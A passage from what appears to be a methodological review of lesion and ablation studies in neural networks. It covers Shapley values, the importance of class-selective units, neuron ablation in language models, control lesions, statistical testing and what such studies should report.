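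Verdinelli and Wasserman also dispute that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated variables. If d variables are identical and the target depends on one of them, each has a Shapley value of the total divided by d, which is close to zero when d is large. A variable that the target doesn't depend on can also get a large value because it correlates with others that matter. This second criticism applies to their own version of the measure, which refits the model for every subset. Suppose two identical units predict 2x and the existing readout gives them weights of 0 and 2. With refitting, the unit with weight 0 has a Shapley value of 2. With the readout fixed, that unit never changes the output, so by one of the Shapley axioms its value is 0.

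Their last objection is the amount of computation. They cite a result that accurate estimates with refitting require a number of sampled subsets proportional to the number of examples, which could mean thousands of refits. They recommend leaving out one variable, refitting, and dividing the increase in error by the variance that the other variables can't predict. For unit 1 this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1, the same value as their decorrelated measure, but for identical units it becomes 0/0. It also misses the joint increase in error of 3.8, so their procedure of growing the group is a useful addition.

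### A test with known answers

The best evidence for Shapley values would come from systems whose important parts are known in advance. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, built such a test case from brain scans of 581 stroke patients. They divided the brain into 41 areas, picked one or two as the source of an imaginary function, and calculated each patient's score from the damage to the chosen areas. They then tested whether four methods could find the sources. Two methods compared or correlated damage with the scores, one area at a time. The other two used all areas together. One computed Shapley values using a trained predictor, and the other measured how much worse a predictor became without information about a given area.

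In one setting, two areas were redundant, so the function failed only if both were damaged. The table shows the share of areas each method classified correctly and the share of inferred importance it assigned to the wrong areas.

| Method | Areas classified correctly | Importance given to wrong areas |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, area by area | 39% | 91% |
| Group comparison, area by area | 47% | 86% |
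| Predictor without one area | 98% | 1% |
| Shapley values | 93% | 12% |

These results support Shapley values less strongly than they appear to. The area-by-area methods failed mainly because strokes damage neighbouring areas together, which doesn't happen when single artificial units are lesioned. Those methods did about as badly when only one area was responsible and there was no redundancy. And leaving out one area at a time did slightly better than the Shapley values.

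That last result is consistent with the earlier points about redundancy, because the method removes an area from the predictor's data, not from the brain. The data include patients with damage to both areas, and the predictor can identify them only from information about both areas. The redundant areas were therefore revealed because the data included joint lesions, and both ways of summarising those lesions worked.

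The case for Shapley values was stronger when the researchers added noise. With random errors in 10 per cent of the scores, 23 per cent of the importance went to the wrong areas using Shapley values, compared with 95 per cent using the predictor method. However, the predictor method also classified every area correctly in the same test, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 95 per cent. In a graded version, Zavaglia and colleagues defined the score for two redundant areas as the average of how intact they were. Under that rule, the effects of damage to each area add up with no interaction, so this version doesn't test redundancy in the sense used here.

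For a few units suspected of substituting for one another, it is better to test all subsets, since six units need only 64 runs and no averaging. For a whole layer, removing units in random orders gives both a cumulative curve and Shapley values from the same runs. The experimenter should keep the individual drops as well as their average. A unit whose removal always causes a drop of 1.9 has the same Shapley value as one whose removal causes drops of 0.19 and 3.61 equally often, and only the spread of the drops distinguishes them.

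## Are selective units more important, and why did studies disagree?

Some units in an image classifier respond strongly to one class of picture and only weakly to the rest. Researchers like to study these selective units because they are easy to interpret, and it seems natural that a network would depend on them most. Some lesion studies since 2018 have found that selective units matter less than other units, while others have found that they matter more. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in protocol.

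### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all other classes. If a unit averages 6 on pictures of birds and 2 on all other pictures, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. For a rectified unit, the index runs from 0 (the same average activity for every class) to 1 (active for one class only).

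A unit can be informative and still have low selectivity. Suppose a unit in a ten-class classifier outputs 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five. It separates the two halves perfectly, but μ_rest is 4/9, so its selectivity is only 0.38. The index also doesn't measure how active a unit is. A unit that averages 0.06 on birds and 0.02 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, although removing it may change almost nothing.

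### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In their digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from its ablation was 0.095, close to no relation. In their CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In their ImageNet network, ablating selective maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. They got similar results with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activity carries about the class and also counts information about several classes.

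They also found that batch normalisation made feature maps less selective and networks more robust to ablation. From these results, they suggested that highly selective units might harm performance and that studying them could mislead researchers, but they said the question needed further work. The comparison with batch normalisation is weak evidence of harm, because batch normalisation changes much else about training.

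### Damage to one class

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* challenged this interpretation by measuring accuracy on each class separately. In its version of AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, ablating a feature map that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a map that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

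Such damage barely changes overall accuracy because each class is a small part of the test. A 50-point drop in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by 0.14 points. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where the same drop in one of ten classes would lower overall accuracy by 5 points unless other classes improved.

In AlexNet, ablating more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as in the CIFAR-10 networks, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class. The two studies therefore agree about overall damage. Both AlexNet correlations pool units from different layers, so differences between layers could explain part of each correlation.

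The drop in the worst-hit class is a risky measure of importance, because the largest of 365 noisy drops will be above zero even if a unit does nothing. As a check, the researchers rotated the layer's activity at random, ablated one direction in the rotated space, and rotated the activity back. Ablating random directions did less damage to each one's worst-hit class than ablating the network's own units did, so noise can't explain the whole effect.

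The researchers also tested whether a unit's selectivity for each class predicts which class is harmed most by ablating the unit. They trained a simple classifier on units from three networks and tested it on units from two others. It was correct for 38 per cent of units, compared with 0.3 per cent for random guessing among 365 classes, so selectivity is a useful but imperfect guide to the damage.

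Cumulative ablation did more damage to individual classes. For each class, the researchers repeatedly removed the unit whose loss lowered accuracy on that class most. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. However, they seem to have chosen the units on the same images they used to measure the drop, which would exaggerate it. They also chose units by damage rather than by selectivity, so the experiment shows that a few units matter greatly to a class but not that selectivity identifies them.

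### When deleting a selective unit helps

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, studied two late layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, with 4,096 units each. They removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero. Their selectivity index compares a unit's response to its best image category with its average response to the others. In one AlexNet example, deleting a unit with an index of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.051 per cent, while deleting one with an index of 0.71 raised it by 0.293 per cent.

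The paper compares very selective units with moderately selective ones. It calls the second unit non-selective, but an index of 0.71 means that the unit responds about six times as strongly to its favourite category as to the others. The median index in that layer was 0.90.

The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19 in the earlier of the two layers, but only −0.09 and −0.10 in the later one. Deleting a typical unit still raised the loss slightly, so the improvement from deletion applies to some selective units, not to units in general.

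Kanda and colleagues then looked at 597 AlexNet units that had above-average selectivity and whose deletion lowered the overall loss. Deleting one of these units typically raised the loss on the category it responded to most and lowered it on the others. The lower loss on the other categories was almost guaranteed, because they had picked units whose deletion lowered the loss across 1,000 categories. The higher loss on the unit's own category supports the idea that selective units help mainly with their own class, since the selection did not guarantee it.

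The improvements may also be specific to the test images. Kanda and colleagues used only the five images in each category that the networks did best on, so a unit that helps with difficult images could look useless or harmful. When they deleted many units together, networks with a mixture of more and less selective units did better than networks with only one kind, which is evidence against treating selective units as dispensable.

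### Pooled layers and cumulative lesions

Selectivity usually increases with depth, while ablating a unit often does more damage in early layers. Pooling the layers can therefore produce a negative correlation even if selective units matter more within every layer, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 5, 6 and 7 points, respectively. Three units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six units.

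Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found this pattern in fully connected networks. They reduced each neuron's activity to on or off and computed its mutual information with the class. They also computed a selectivity score, the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the neuron's on/off distribution for any one class and its distribution for all images. They then zeroed neurons cumulatively, starting with either the lowest or the highest scores, because they expected single lesions to reveal little in such redundant networks.

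When they ranked all the neurons of a digit-recognition network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing random ones. Most of these neurons were in the first layer, and the second layer depended on their output. When they ranked each layer separately, the neurons with high scores generally mattered more. Exceptions included the second layer of a network for classifying clothing pictures, where removing the least selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones. The relation between a neuron's score and its importance was also weak in networks with batch normalisation or sigmoid units (whose output is a smooth S-shaped function of their input).

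Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, because they also calculated the correlation for each layer and still found a negative correlation in the early layers. They found none in the later layers. Cumulative ablation doesn't always show that selective units are more important either. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) divided the layers of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, into four successive groups and removed units from one group at a time. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order in the first three groups, but more damage in the last.

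Batch normalisation may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in the convolutional networks in their main experiments, the standard ResNet-50 also has it, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation in networks that had it. The pooling problem may also still contribute, because each of the four groups in ResNet-50 contains several layers.

### Activity level and the replacement value

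None of these studies compared selective and unselective units with the same level of activity. This matters because a selective unit has low activity for most classes, and all of the studies relied mainly on zero ablation, which does more damage when a unit's average activity is high.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Each of three units outputs 1 on one of ten equally common classes and 1 or less on the other nine. A linear least-squares readout gives each unit a weight of 1 and stays fixed when a unit is ablated. As derived earlier, zero ablation then raises the mean squared error by the unit's variance plus its squared mean, and mean ablation raises it by the variance alone.

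| Selectivity | Activity on the other nine classes | Cost, zero ablation | Cost, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the example, the most selective unit matters least under zero ablation but most under mean ablation. A negative correlation between selectivity and damage could therefore come partly from replacing activations with zero. The example shows only that the choice of replacement value can reverse the ranking of units by importance, because real networks are nonlinear and their selective units may have higher peak activations or larger outgoing weights. Repeating the correlations with mean ablation would be a simple test.

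Differences in activity can also make selective units look more important than they are. In one 250-neuron layer of Amjad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 neurons were active. Removing those 70 made classification impossible, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. Ranking that layer's neurons by selectivity therefore mostly separates active neurons from silent ones. Hayne and colleagues grouped units by both selectivity and activity, and found that removing units high in both did the most damage.

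### Does a network need to learn selective units?

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that ablation can't settle whether selectivity is useful. A trained network's remaining weights developed alongside the missing unit. A large drop in performance may mean only that the network came to depend on a unit it could have learned to do without, and a small drop may only reflect redundancy. Neither result shows how well the network would have done if it had never learned selective units.

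They therefore changed selectivity during training, using the loss

classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They averaged the selectivity index within each convolutional layer and then across layers, so that the larger late layers wouldn't dominate. They left out the output layer because it has to be selective. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starts.

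| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No effect |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength Leavitt and Morcos tried. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent when α was 5. They conclude that selective units are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance, and that the amount of selectivity networks learn by themselves can even lower their performance.

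The penalty might only have spread selectivity over combinations of units. To check, the researchers searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than move selectivity elsewhere. But in the last two convolutional layers, the highest selectivity the search found hardly changed. The networks may still need strongly class-specific information near the output, even if not in single units.

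This experiment, like the design comparisons in the first section, compares networks that were trained differently, so it provides little evidence about which units an ordinary trained network relies on.

A later position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), describes a stronger lesion test. If single selective units matter, ablating one should lower accuracy on examples that contain its preferred feature, in proportion to its selectivity. If networks rely more on selective combinations of units, ablating those combinations should do more damage than ablating single units. The AlexNet study had already measured damage by class and compared units with random directions, but not with directions chosen for their selectivity.

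### Selectivity early in training

If trained networks can do without so much selectivity, why do they learn it? Ranadive and colleagues followed ResNet-50 through training and found that selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three groups of layers but stayed high in the last group.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three groups, with α set to −20. Networks trained with the penalty from the start were significantly less accurate than ordinary ones, but those where it began after the first epoch or later were almost as accurate. They conclude that selective units are essential very early in training, and that those in the early and middle layers of a finished network are mostly left over from that stage.

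This is consistent with the earlier benefit from penalising selectivity, because the effect depends on the strength of the penalty. With α at −1, the value that worked best in ResNet18, penalising selectivity from the start of training made little difference to ResNet-50.

It is less clear that the loss of selectivity itself caused the harm. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also made the networks much worse. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity, but any strong extra term in the loss might disrupt the start of training. Penalizing an unrelated property equally strongly would help distinguish these explanations.

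The lesions made during training give only limited support for a special role for selective units. Removing these units did more damage early in training than later, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. But in the first three groups of layers, removing units in random order did more damage than removing selective units at every stage of training.

### Tests in language models

Recent studies of language models mostly compare damage across languages or kinds of task, so they are closer to the class-specific test than to the overall one. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons tied to Chinese or English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. They ranked neurons by activity multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much each neuron affects predictions in a language, then zeroed the top neurons and measured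 the loss on 44 new sentences in each language.

Ablating Chinese neurons damaged Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating English neurons damaged English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between the languages, seven of the nine models they tested showed a significant effect for Chinese, and seven showed one for English. A claim that Chinese is localised and English is not would therefore depend on how the analyst defines a language neuron.

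Adding the two effects gives a more robust result. Suppose a model's Chinese is more fragile, so that any lesion damages it by f more than it damages English. This raises the apparent selectivity of the Chinese lesion by f and lowers that of the English lesion by f, so their sum doesn't change. With the gradient-based ranking, the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the two effects were +8.8 and −4.2, for a sum of +4.6.

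A comparison of only two languages can't show that a neuron is specific to one of them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven languages and found that 93.3 per cent of the Chinese-associated neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were shared with other languages. More than half were in a group shared with Japanese. Wu and colleagues would count such a neuron as Chinese, because they had no Japanese sentences. The 2026 study also found that lesions became steadily less selective as they included more neurons.

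*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested whether selective damage depends on the replacement value. Using counterfactual replacement to ablate the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest estimated contribution to language tasks lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on those tasks and 0.4 points on others. The main finding, that each domain depends most on its own neurons, held under counterfactual, mean and zero replacement. Because the researchers chose neurons for their estimated effect on a domain, the damage to that domain is unsurprising, and the small size of the damage to other domains is more informative.

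*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for text about different cultures. Zeroing the neurons tied to a culture mainly made text about that culture harder to predict, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect.

Overall scores can mislead in language models as well. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons selective for the "agent" of a sentence, the one who acts, then fine-tuned the model. In the largest model tested, the overall score rose by 5.8 points. The study attributes this to interference between roles and recommends using its role-specific scores instead of the overall score. It ran each test only once, and the score before ablation was just 5.4 per cent, so the rise may not be reliable.

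Neurons can also be important without being selective. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) used activity and the gradient of the loss to choose neurons in models that handle both images and text, without requiring that the neurons prefer any class. Ablating a small number of them made the models collapse.

### Which claims hold across protocols?

The table compares the lesion studies of image classifiers by what they removed and measured. All of them left the remaining weights fixed.

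| Study | Units removed | Layers | Damage measured | Effect of removing more selective units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Singly | Pooled | Overall | Similar or less damage |
| Morcos and colleagues | Singly | Separate | Overall | Less damage in early layers, no relation in later ones |
| *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* | Singly | Pooled | Overall | Less damage |
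| *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* | Singly | Pooled | Worst-hit class | More damage |
| Kanda and colleagues | Singly | Separate | Overall | Less damage |
| Amjad and colleagues | Cumulatively | Separate | Overall | Usually more damage |
| Ranadive and colleagues | Cumulatively | Four groups | Overall | Less damage, except in the last group |

Whether selective units matter more or less overall than other units depends on the layer, the type of network and the method of removal, so neither claim holds in general. Using mean ablation might also change the result.

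The most broadly supported claim is that lesioning selective units tends to do the most damage to particular classes or domains, often the ones the units prefer. This holds for single units in image classifiers and for groups of neurons in language models, and the language-model result also holds under three replacement values. The pattern is an average, and for many individual units, the lesion does the most damage to a class other than the one the unit prefers.

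The evidence that networks learn more selectivity than they need comes from training experiments with a few convolutional image classifiers. The claim holds in those networks for moderate penalties on selectivity, and in ResNet-50 even for a strong penalty that begins after the first epoch.

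## What controls should a lesion study run, and what should it report?

Suppose an experimenter ablates 50 units that respond strongly to faces, and the network's accuracy on faces falls by 10 points. The network relied on those units, at least under the chosen replacement value. But ablating any 50 units might have lowered accuracy as much, so the drop doesn't show that these units were important because they respond to faces. To show that, the experimenter needs control lesions, a fair way of choosing the units, and an estimate of how much the drop could vary by chance.

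### Random sets of the same size

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of units chosen at random. If a study ablates 50 selected units, this control helps show whether the effect is specific to those units or would follow from losing any 50.

The experimenter needs several random sets for comparison, because the damage from ablating them varies from set to set. With 99 random sets, the experimenter can see where the damage from ablating the target set falls in that range. If the target set were itself random, ablating it would do more damage than ablating any of the other 99 only one time in 100.

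Kousar and Zia show that a control with only one random shuffle can be misleading. Their control for ablating a block shuffles the components of the change, keeping its size the same. For the first block of Swin-T, an image classifier built from attention layers, the real ablation did 1.65 points more damage than the first shuffle, but only 0.32 points more than the average of ten shuffles. In the largest MambaVision model, ablating each of three blocks did 0.12 to 0.14 points more damage than a single shuffle. With ten shuffles, the differences shrank to between 0 and 0.09 points, and none was significant.

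### Sets that match on other properties

Randomly chosen units are often too weak a control. For instance, many of them may be nearly silent, so removing a set of active units will do more damage whatever those units respond to. A matched control removes units that resemble the target units in average activity, variance, layer and outgoing weight. As earlier examples showed, differences in activity, variance or layer can distort how important selective units appear. Differences in outgoing weight can too, because removing a unit with strong connections to the next layer can do more damage than removing a weakly connected one that responds to the same thing.

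The experimenter can build such a control by pairing each target unit with another unit from the same layer that has similar values, then checking that the averages of the two sets agree. Some target units will have no good match, and the experimenter should report how many.

Controls can also be matched on too many properties. Under mean ablation, removing either of two units with the same variance and the same weight in a fixed least-squares readout does the same damage, so comparing units matched on both properties could never show a difference. An experimenter should match on properties that offer a rival explanation for the result. Average activity is such a property when the question is whether face units matter because of their selectivity. If the question is only whether the network relies on face units more than on other units, large outgoing weights are part of the answer, and the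 controls shouldn't be matched on them.

Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, ran two matched controls for the same lesion. They simulated networks of 1,000 neurons that communicate by brief pulses. A few neurons, called hubs, had far more connections (synapses) than the rest. The lesion removed the 7.5 per cent of excitatory neurons with the most synapses. Removing the same number of ordinary neurons would remove fewer synapses, so they used two controls. One removed equally many excitatory neurons at random, and the other removed as many synapses as the lesion did, at random, but kept all the neurons. They measured how strongly the network responded to a brief stimulus and, separately, how regular its shared rhythm was (its coherence, a signal-to-noise ratio).

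| Lesion | Peak response to the stimulus | Peak coherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 50 pulses per second | 20 |
| Random neurons | Slightly lower | 17 |
| Random synapses | About 38 | 13 |
| Hubs | About 10 | 11 |

Jagdev and colleagues conclude that neither the number of neurons nor the number of synapses explains the damage. The stimulus response supports this well. The evidence from coherence is weaker, because removing random synapses accounts for 7 of the 9 points lost. The figures average at least 30 simulated trials, but the study reports no significance test for the difference between 13 and 11.

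Neither control matches both the number of neurons and the number of synapses removed. A control could match both by removing random neurons, then random synapses until the synapse counts agree. The random-synapse control also drew from the whole network, including the synapses of inhibitory neurons, whereas hubs send only excitatory signals. Losing some inhibition may have offset part of the lost excitation and made this control too mild.

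The size of a lesion can mean either the number of filters removed or the percentage of the layer removed. When Meyes and colleagues compared the layers of VGG-19, they ablated the same percentage of filters in each. Later layers have more filters, so more were removed from them.

### Controls for whole blocks and joint lesions

When Kousar and Zia ablated blocks of the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points. Shuffled changes of the same size at that block lowered it by 1.29 points on average, and a second control, which kept the size of each component but flipped the signs of about half of them, lowered it by 1.35. Ablating this block changed the network's activity more than ablating any other, and the network is sensitive to changes of any kind there. Without these controls, the researchers would have ranked the block as the most important.

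The control for a joint lesion should also preserve how the removed parts relate to one another. Ablating all six attention blocks of the same model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while shuffling each block's change separately lowered it by 4.2 points. But separate shuffles also destroy any alignment between the blocks' changes, and aligned changes can add up in the real lesion. When Kousar and Zia used one shared shuffle for all the blocks in a stage (a group of consecutive layers), accuracy fell by 7.8 points. The remaining gap of 12.8 points is better evidence that the blocks' content matters than the original gap of 16.4 points.

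The same applies to sets of units. If the target units correlate strongly with one another, ablating a control set of less correlated units may do less damage for that reason alone.

### Choosing units on one part of the data

Suppose a network has 1,000 units, none of which has any real effect on accuracy. Ablating any one of them changes whether the network is right on 20 of 1,000 test images, and each change is equally likely to add an error or remove one. Among this many units, the most harmful ablation will typically add 17 errors and remove 3, so accuracy falls by 1.4 percentage points. An experimenter who picks this unit and reports its drop on the same images would mistake noise for importance, because the unit's expected drop on 1,000 new images is zero.

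A lesion study should choose units using one part of the data and measure the damage on another. If the study also fits a readout, the readout needs a third part. When data are scarce, the experimenter can choose units on one half and measure the damage on the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

When Meyes and colleagues ablated pairs of neurons in their digit network, they used the same data to choose a pair and to measure its effect. They singled out neurons 4 and 16 because, of the 190 pairs in the 20-neuron layer, this pair's joint damage exceeded the sum of its single effects by the most. Because it was chosen for being the largest, the measured excess is probably a little too high, although 10,000 test images should keep the exaggeration small.

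Related examples should not be split between the data used to choose units and the data used to test them. If an experimenter chooses attention heads using one sentence template and tests them on the same template with different names, the test won't show whether the heads matter for the task or only for that wording. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends testing on held-out families of prompts for this reason.

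Splitting the data doesn't help if the experimenter tries many thresholds, metrics and replacement values on the final test data and reports the combination that worked. Leavitt and Morcos warn about this freedom to choose in interpretability research, and ask researchers to state what result they expect and what result would show no effect.

### Other tasks, other orders and other networks

Testing an unrelated task shows whether the damage is specific. Without this test, an experimenter may mistake a lesion that harms every task for one that harms only face recognition. Li and Subramani found such general damage when they ablated circuits in language models. The second task should be about as fragile as the first, because an easy task may survive a lesion that damages a hard one. A stronger design adds a second lesion that is expected to harm the second task but not the first, as Wu and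 colleagues did with Chinese and English neurons.

A cumulative ablation study should remove units in several random orders, because the result from a single order may be peculiar to that order. It should plot the spread of the resulting curves as well as their average.

A study that finds a lesion does no harm needs a positive control, a case where the same procedure should do damage. Kousar and Zia tested settings that MambaVision's Mamba layers compute afresh for each image. Freezing these settings in one layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points, but the method might just have been too weak. So they ran the same code on a small language model with Mamba layers that had to copy random sequences when they were repeated. Freezing any one of the three kinds of setting at its average reduced copying accuracy from 19 per cent to zero.

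Repeating the study on several trained networks shows which results are general. Meyes and colleagues first noticed in a single network that neurons mattered more when training had changed their incoming weights more. The weights of the four neurons they considered suitable for pruning had hardly changed. They then trained 20 more networks from different random starting weights and ablated all 400 first-layer neurons. The relation held on average, and only two of the 20 networks departed from it on one of the two correlation measures.

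On average, neurons differed more in their importance for the digits 1 and 4 than for the digit 2, but individual networks often had a different pattern. A study of only one network could have reported that network's pattern as a fact about digit recognition.

Comparisons across networks need quantities that don't depend on the identity of a neuron, such as correlations or the largest drop in each network.

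### What accuracy hides

Accuracy changes only when an answer changes. In the earlier example with two face units, the network answers "face" if their activities add up to more than 0.75. For a picture with a face, the sum is 2, a margin of 1.25 above the threshold. Setting one unit to zero reduces the sum to 1 and the margin to 0.25. The network still gets every picture right, but a little noise could now produce errors. For a classifier, the usual margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers.

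Loss also registers damage that accuracy misses, but it can improve even when the network makes more mistakes. When Kousar and Zia froze the settings in all six Mamba layers of the smallest model, accuracy fell by 1.1 points while the loss improved. The intact network was underconfident. It gave its top answer an average probability of 61 per cent but was right 82 per cent of the time. Freezing the settings raised this confidence to 73 per cent, closer to its accuracy, which improved the loss.

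Rescaling all the scores changes the network's confidence and the margin, but not the rank of the correct class among all 1,000, so Kousar and Zia also recorded this rank. A study that reports accuracy, loss and either margin or rank lets readers tell a change in confidence from a change in the order of the answers.

Floor and ceiling effects can hide differences between lesions. If two lesions both reduce a ten-class network to 10 per cent accuracy, which is chance, the experiment can't show which one did more damage. Repeating it with smaller lesions would show the difference. A very easy test may leave accuracy at 100 per cent after a lesion that would lower accuracy on harder examples.

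An ablation that lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points can't do a whole point more damage than its control. Kousar and Zia therefore divided the typical difference between real and shuffled ablations by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.20, 0.42 and 0.25 for the three sizes of MambaVision, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure, MambaVision resembles Swin-T, although its absolute differences are much smaller.

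### How certain is the drop?

The intact and lesioned networks should run on the same inputs, and the analysis should compare them input by input. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 80 to 78 per cent. If each network had been tested on a separate set of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, and the drop could easily be chance. If both were tested on the same images, and the lesion turned 25 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. McNemar's test uses only the 30 images whose result changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0003.

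For other measures, the experimenter can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the test inputs with replacement and computes the difference between the two networks on each sample. The spread of these differences gives a confidence interval. If several inputs come from one source, such as photographs of the same person, the bootstrap should resample whole sources.

To show that the target lesion does more damage than the control lesion, a study should compare the two directly. Even if only the target lesion differs significantly from the intact network, the two drops in performance may be too close to tell apart, as they may have been in Cavus and colleagues' test of hallucination neurons.

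A confidence interval computed over inputs describes one trained network, which is enough for a claim about that particular model. For a claim about a type of network, the sample size is the number of trained networks, and adding test images doesn't increase it. The 400 neurons in Meyes and colleagues' study come from 20 networks, so they aren't 400 independent observations. Kousar and Zia could not measure variation between trained networks because the developers of MambaVision had released only one trained copy of each size.

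A study that tests many units needs to correct for the number of tests. In the example with 1,000 useless units, about 41 would pass an uncorrected test at the 5 per cent level, half of them because their removal seemed to help. The Holm procedure, which Kousar and Zia used across blocks, sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first probability that is too large to pass. To pass the first step in the example, a unit would need at least 19 losses or 19 gains among its 20 changes. Because this is very strict, studies that screen thousands of units often limit the expected share of false discoveries instead, then retest the selected units on new data.

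A unit may be important even if ablating it causes no statistically significant drop, since the test may have had too few inputs to detect the effect. To show that a unit is unimportant, the experimenter can set a margin below which an effect is too small to matter and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. Kousar and Zia used a margin of 0.10 points. They chose it after a pilot with one shuffle per block but before the main runs, partly because two equally valid shuffles of the same block often gave results that differed by about that much.

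### What to report

The table lists what readers need to interpret a lesion result. Every study should report the items marked "Minimum", even if only to say that it ran no control or refitted nothing.

| What to report | Minimum | Reason | Conclusion that an omission blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit, its layer and the exact point of the lesion | Yes | A lesion before a rectifier can differ from one after it | This component caused the drop |
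| Whether the experimenter overwrote activity or edited weights | No | A leftover bias can keep the unit active | The unit was silent |
| The replacement value and the data behind it | Yes | Different values can give very different drops | The drop reflects lost information |
| What the experimenter refitted, and on which data | Yes | A fixed readout measures reliance, a refitted one unique contribution | The network relies on the unit, or other units can't replace it |
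| The penalty, the scaling of activities and the tuning rule | If the study fits a readout | They determine how similar units share the weight | A unit's weight reflects the layer and not the fitting procedure |
| How the network's normalisation layers ran | No | Statistics taken from each batch change with the lesion | Only the target unit changed |
| Single or joint removal, and the order | Yes | Substitutes can hide the effect of a single lesion | A unit with a small effect is unimportant |
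| How the experimenter chose the units, and on which data | Yes | Picking the largest drop exaggerates it | The drop will be as large on new data |
| The controls, what they match and the number of draws | Yes | Removing any units may do damage | The chosen units are special |
| The metric, the intact score and the chance level | Yes | The same drop can be minor or nearly total | The damage is large or small |
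| Uncertainty over inputs and over networks | Yes | Both can produce a drop by chance | The drop is real, or other networks would show it |
| The code and random seeds | No | Written methods rarely cover every setting | Others can reproduce the exact figures |

The items outside the minimum set are still worth reporting in a sentence each, although a study can often support its main claim without them and readers can usually find them in the code if it is public.

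### Existing guidance

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on the inner workings of networks has no widely enforced standard for checking experiments. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made the two impossible to compare.

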